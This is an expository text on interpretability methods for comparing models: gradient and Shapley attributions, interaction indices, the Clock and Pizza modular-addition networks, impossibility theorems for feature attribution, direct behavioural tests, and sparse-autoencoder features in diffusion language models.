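Two models that give the same output for every text can still have different gradients, because gradients are only guaranteed to match when the models compute the same function of their internal vectors. Suppose two models each represent a word by the number 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. One returns this number and the other returns its square. Their outputs agree with and without the word, and deleting the word gives it a score of 1 in both. But Gradient × Input gives it a score of 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. Gradient-based comparisons of language models, such as the one of 239 models, can therefore reflect differences that don't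 appear in the models' outputs for any text.

Networks can be equally accurate without being functionally equivalent, like the text classifiers that predicted alike but ranked words differently. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), compared models that all performed well and differed only in their training seed. Their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study suggests that different initialisations led to different, equally valid internal representations. If the attribution method satisfies the axiom, however, different representations can change the maps only by also changing the models' outputs on some inputs.

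Such disagreement is hard to avoid when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in that case. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, any single ranking that includes the pair must be wrong about one of the models. This is a problem for someone who wants one ranking for every model a training recipe produces, but an auditor comparing two particular models can use a separate ranking for each.

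### Three rules with the same Shapley values

Attributions do not fully determine a model's behaviour either. For example, three models might each read a note with two clinical signs. The first adds half a point for each sign, the second returns 1 only if both signs are present (an AND rule), and the third returns 1 if at least one is present (an OR rule).

| | Additive | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
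| Score with neither sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with either sign alone | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Score with both signs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each sign | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out score of each sign | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A doctor would want to know which of these rules a triage model follows, since the AND model misses every patient with only one sign. The Shapley values are the same under each rule, but the leave-one-out scores differ.

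The last row measures the interaction directly. For units $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other units that are present, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

A positive value means that the two units add more together than separately, and a negative value means that they partly replace each other. With more than two units, the result depends on $S$, so an interaction index averages over the possible sets. One such index, the Shapley Taylor interaction index, divides each dividend equally among the pairs of units in its set:

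$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \ni i,j} \frac{d(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}$$

Models that behave differently can have the same pairwise indices. If a model returns 1 only when three units are all present, the dividend of 1 belongs to the three together, and each pair gets an index of 1/3. A model that returns 1/3 for any two units and 1 for all three also has an index of 1/3 for each pair. A complete description of a model's behaviour would need every dividend, one for each non-empty coalition.

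Twenty units form 190 pairs. Calculating the index exactly takes the same million or so runs as exact Shapley values, so an auditor who has already evaluated every coalition can compute the interactions without further runs. Measuring interactions only at the complete input, by removing each unit and each pair, takes just 211 runs. This is enough to reveal that two signs are redundant, but not if a third sign duplicates them both.

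Interactions are noisier than single attributions because each combines four scores. If the auditor estimates each score from 100 sampled answers and the probability is near 0.5, the standard error of one interaction is about 0.10.

Interactions also depend on the output scale. The earlier models with log-odds of $2u_1 + u_2$ and $4u_1 + 2u_2$ have no interaction in log-odds, but in probability their interactions are −0.16 and −0.37. An auditor who used probabilities would think the units are more redundant in the second model, when that model is only more confident.

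### Interactions in language and speech models

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, used sampling to estimate interactions between tokens in GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in masked tokens. In both models, tokens interacted less when they were further apart, or further from the token the model had to predict.

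Singhvi and colleagues then tested whether grammar affects how strongly words interact, apart from the distance between them. They counted the grammatical links separating two words in a sentence and compared only pairs with the same spacing. In GPT-2, grammatically closer words interacted more in every comparison with a significant result. In BERT, some significant results showed this pattern and others showed the reverse. They describe the correlation in GPT-2 as strong, but it was only between −0.05 and −0.09.

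An earlier version of the work, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reported the opposite, that BERT's interactions followed grammar more closely than GPT-2's. It cut sentences off at 50 tokens and the later version at 20, which may or may not explain the reversal. Correlations this small are a weak basis for ranking two models, especially because GPT-2 uses only the words before its target while BERT uses those on both sides.

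The results for idioms are more convincing. In the later version, tokens within a fixed expression interacted more in both models than other token pairs the same distance apart. The effect was larger for expressions whose meaning does not follow from their words, such as "close call", than for "near miss", whose words keep their ordinary meanings. In a speech recogniser, neighbouring stretches of sound interacted more where a consonant meets a vowel than where two consonants meet. This fits phonetics, since consonants change how adjacent vowels sound.

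Singhvi and colleagues present these interactions as a view of the models' internal processing, but they calculated them from the models' outputs, so the results describe behaviour. The results show that the effect of "close call" on the output differs from the sum of the effects of its words, but they don't show where or how the network combines the words. The measure is the length of a vector of interactions over many outputs, so it also drops the sign of the interaction, and the AND and OR rules would both get a value of 1.

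### AND-like and OR-like image classifiers

Jiang and colleagues' comparison of thirteen image classifiers keeps more of this distinction. They found the small sets of grid cells that preserved 90% of a model's confidence, then deleted cells from each set one at a time and counted the subsets that still preserved at least 50%. A low count means the cells work more like an AND rule, since removing one or two destroys the prediction. A high count means confidence declines gradually, which they call compositional behaviour. They call a model disjunctive if it can rely on any of several small sets, as in an OR rule.

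The table gives the average number of such subsets per image when the missing cells were blurred or filled with grey. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with some design features taken from transformers, and LeViT-256 is a transformer trained partly to reproduce the outputs of a convolutional network.

| Model | Blurred | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 297 | 234 |
| LeViT-256 | 254 | 235 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 5,360 | 769 |
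| Swin-T | 7,268 | 1,374 |

The top two models rank in the same order with both operators, but Swin-T's count is 24 times ResNet50's with blurring and only 6 times with grey pixels. Some of the difference between models also comes from set size, because a set of eight cells has four times as many subsets as a set of six.

Jiang and colleagues then changed one component at a time, which avoids much of the confounding in comparisons of public models. Normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network, had the largest effect. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation reduced the count by 78% in variants of both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. This is good evidence that the kind of normalisation affects how these models respond to missing regions.

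Explaining this result required examining the networks' internal activations. In the networks with batch normalisation, a few channels (groups of internal values that respond to one kind of pattern) had much higher activations than the rest. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, while layer normalisation rescales across channels, so a few strong channels may dominate networks that use batch normalisation. The activations support this explanation but do not prove it, and the subset counts could not have suggested it.

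### Why a difference is stronger evidence than a match

If the units, removal operator, output score and attribution method are the same for two models, exact attributions can differ only if the models' scores differ for some coalition. The size of the difference also sets a minimum. Each term in a Shapley value is the difference between two scores. If two models' scores are never more than $\varepsilon$ apart, their Shapley values for a unit are therefore never more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Conversely, a gap of 2.5, as for "not" in the "not good" example, means that the models' scores are at least 1.25 apart on some edited input. (The largest gap there is 4, on the complete phrase.)

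A difference that clearly exceeds the noise floor is thus evidence that the models behave differently on the edited inputs, though they may behave the same on the original input. For example, the AND and OR models give the same output for a note with both signs, and their leave-one-out scores differ only because their outputs differ for notes with one sign.

If two models return different scores for the same input, their internal computations must differ, but the difference can be trivial. For example, a model whose log-odds are always twice another's might be a copy of it with one extra multiplication at the end, and the attributions would not show where that step is.

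Equal attributions are weak evidence that two models work the same way internally. With ten units and a score of zero for the empty input, a model has 1,023 scores, one for each non-empty subset of the units, but only ten Shapley values. The scores can therefore vary in 1,013 independent ways without changing any attribution. Even if all 1,023 scores match, the models may compute them differently.

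### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two such computations in small networks trained on the same task, adding two numbers modulo 59. This means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. A clock adds hours modulo 12, so three hours after 10 it is 1.

One network was a standard one-layer transformer. In the other, the attention weights were constant, so attention could not adapt to the input. Both answered every question correctly, and both represented the numbers as points on circles. They continued differently:

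- The standard transformer used the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two points and reads off the result. This requires multiplication, which attention can provide.
- The other network used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the nearest line. This requires absolute values but no multiplication.

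The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network gets around this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

For numbers $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the logits from a single circle are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

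where $w$ depends on the spacing of the numbers.

An auditor could treat the two numbers as units, remove a number by replacing it with a random one, and score whether the network still returns the original sum. The network does this one time in 59 when either or both numbers are replaced. Each number therefore has a Shapley value of 0.49, in both networks and in any other network that always adds correctly.

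The logit of the correct answer is more informative. By the formulas above, each number's Shapley value for this logit is 1/2 in the Clock and half of $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ in the Pizza. The shares are still 50% each for every pair of numbers, so comparing them would not distinguish the two models. The totals differ, because the Pizza's total shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

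Zhong and colleagues used this pattern to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the correct logit varied among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation among all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The networks' outputs therefore differ, and someone with access to the logits could find the pattern. But they could use it to identify the algorithm only if they already had the two formulas, which came from studying the networks' internals.

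The algorithm did not depend only on the architecture. When the researchers gradually strengthened attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. The study covers a single arithmetic task, so it doesn't show how often large models use different algorithms to reach the same answers.

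### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether an attribution can show how a model responds to changes in one feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over a set of reference inputs (the baseline). Their definition of linear concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature. A linear method gives each feature in such a model the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

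The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption.

Under these assumptions, a model can combine any local behaviour with any attribution. Suppose, for example, that a lender's model uses only income, and its output for an applicant is 0.6. If its average output over the baseline is also 0.6, then by completeness, the attribution must be zero. Yet the output could be rising, falling or flat near the applicant's income, because the outputs at distant incomes can always bring the average to 0.6.

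Therefore, no test based only on the attribution can be reliable for all possible models. If a test detects a certain behaviour in at least a fraction $s$ of cases for every model that has it, its guaranteed rate of correct rejections for models without it is at most $1-s$, which random guessing also achieves.

This is a worst case that might not apply to trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed the effect of small changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

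The theorem does not directly cover shared units that are either present or removed, because it needs features with more than a few possible values. But such units have a similar problem, because a unit's effects in different coalitions can cancel, as those of "good" partly did in the "not good" example. A unit with a Shapley value of zero can therefore have any effect on the output when it is removed from the complete input. Leave-one-out scores avoid this problem because they measure only that effect.

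The theorem also limits what we can infer when two models' attributions differ. The models can behave identically near the applicant's income and still have different attributions, because they differ at distant incomes in the baseline. Different attributions show that the models differ somewhere, but not that they would treat this applicant differently after a small rise in income.

### Direct tests

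Despite these results, an auditor with a precise question can usually test it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this themselves, and prove that running the model enough times will show whether it responds to a feature, provided its output cannot change arbitrarily fast. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether small changes to ten pixels affect the output. By their formula, five runs would be enough for one pixel.

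With shared units, direct tests often take even less computation. To find out whether two models respond to the name in a request for legal advice, the auditor can replace it with several other names and compare the outputs. Testing twenty replacements takes 21 runs per model, including one with the original name, if the model returns probabilities. This shows whether the name affects the output without averaging over coalitions in which most of the request is missing. Attributions are still useful for choosing which units to test when there are many.

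Direct tests can also narrow down what a model uses within a unit. *Signal or noise?* notes that when a heatmap highlights the T-wave, the last large wave of a heartbeat in an electrocardiogram, the model could be using the wave's height, its shape or the interval that ends with it. If the auditor changes the height but not the timing, and only one of two models changes its answer, the models use the wave differently even if their heatmaps match.

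Tests of this kind can help distinguish between two candidate mechanisms if the mechanisms would produce different outputs. For the modular addition networks, an auditor could choose pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle. The Pizza algorithm would produce lower logits for these pairs, but the Clock algorithm would not. A drop would be evidence against the Clock algorithm, but it would not prove that the network uses the Pizza algorithm, because a third algorithm might have the same weakness.

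### Testing one model's regions on another

Jiang and colleagues cross-tested classifiers by revealing the image regions important to one and measuring another's confidence. This shows whether the same regions are useful to both, but it is still evidence about behaviour. Because the scores need a reference point, the table gives normalised scores for three classifiers, where 0 is a fully blurred image and 1 is the original. The close relatives have nearly the same architecture, or the same architecture with different training. VGG19 is an older convolutional network.

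| Model tested | Its own heatmap | Heatmap from a close relative | Heatmap from VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| ResNet50-C1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| ConvNeXt-T-3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The regions found important for VGG19 were about as useful to each model as those found for a closely related model, or more useful. The score of 0.82 between VGG19 and Swin-T is therefore not evidence that the two use different features, even though it is well below Swin-T's score with its own heatmap. Swin-T's score with its own heatmap is high partly because the search for important regions was tuned to Swin-T.

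The scores are also asymmetric. ConvNeXt-T reached 0.82 with VGG19's heatmaps, but VGG19 reached only 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's. Jiang and colleagues take such gaps to mean that older convolutional networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those that newer networks use. Alternatively, VGG19 may score lower on partly blurred images, whichever regions are visible. Revealing random regions of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

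### Comparing internal features

Claims about mechanism need evidence from inside the models, preferably from interventions. Zhong and colleagues changed the representations of the numbers so that only one circle remained. As expected from the two algorithms, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for particular differences between the numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. This is stronger evidence than a match between a formula and the outputs, because the researchers altered the part of the network that the hypothesis is about and correctly predicted what would fail.

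Internal features are hard to compare across models because networks have no common list of internal parts, which is the problem shared input units were meant to solve. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections does not change the function a network computes, but a neuron-by-neuron comparison would show a difference that does not matter. Black-box attributions, however, can miss internal differences that are important.

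Sparse autoencoders offer units that are easier to interpret. They are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Diffusion language models start from masked or corrupted text and refine all its positions over many steps. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on four such models in *Steering Without Breaking*, identified features linked to topic, sentiment and style, and adjusted these features to steer the generated text.

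The researchers also measured the cosine similarity of features across models. MDLM and SEDD share their architecture and training data but not their training objective, and their average similarity was 0.08. MDLM shares its type of objective with two much larger models, DREAM and LLaDA, and its similarity to them was 0.23 and 0.15. The researchers conclude that the objective shapes the features more than the architecture does. However, SEDD is the only one of the four with its objective, so anything else unusual about SEDD could also explain its low similarity to MDLM. All the similarities are low, and interpreting them requires knowing how similar the features are when two autoencoders are trained on the same model with different seeds.

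Models that do not share features can still be compared by when their features become active during generation. Zhou and colleagues also recorded this timing for the features of a topic. In MDLM, 71% of the change happened in the first eighth of the steps, while in DREAM all of it happened in the last quarter. When they concentrated interventions on the steps when each attribute was forming, they balanced control and text quality better than when they intervened equally at every step, which is evidence that the timing matters for the output. Neither the recording nor the interventions are possible for a model behind an API.
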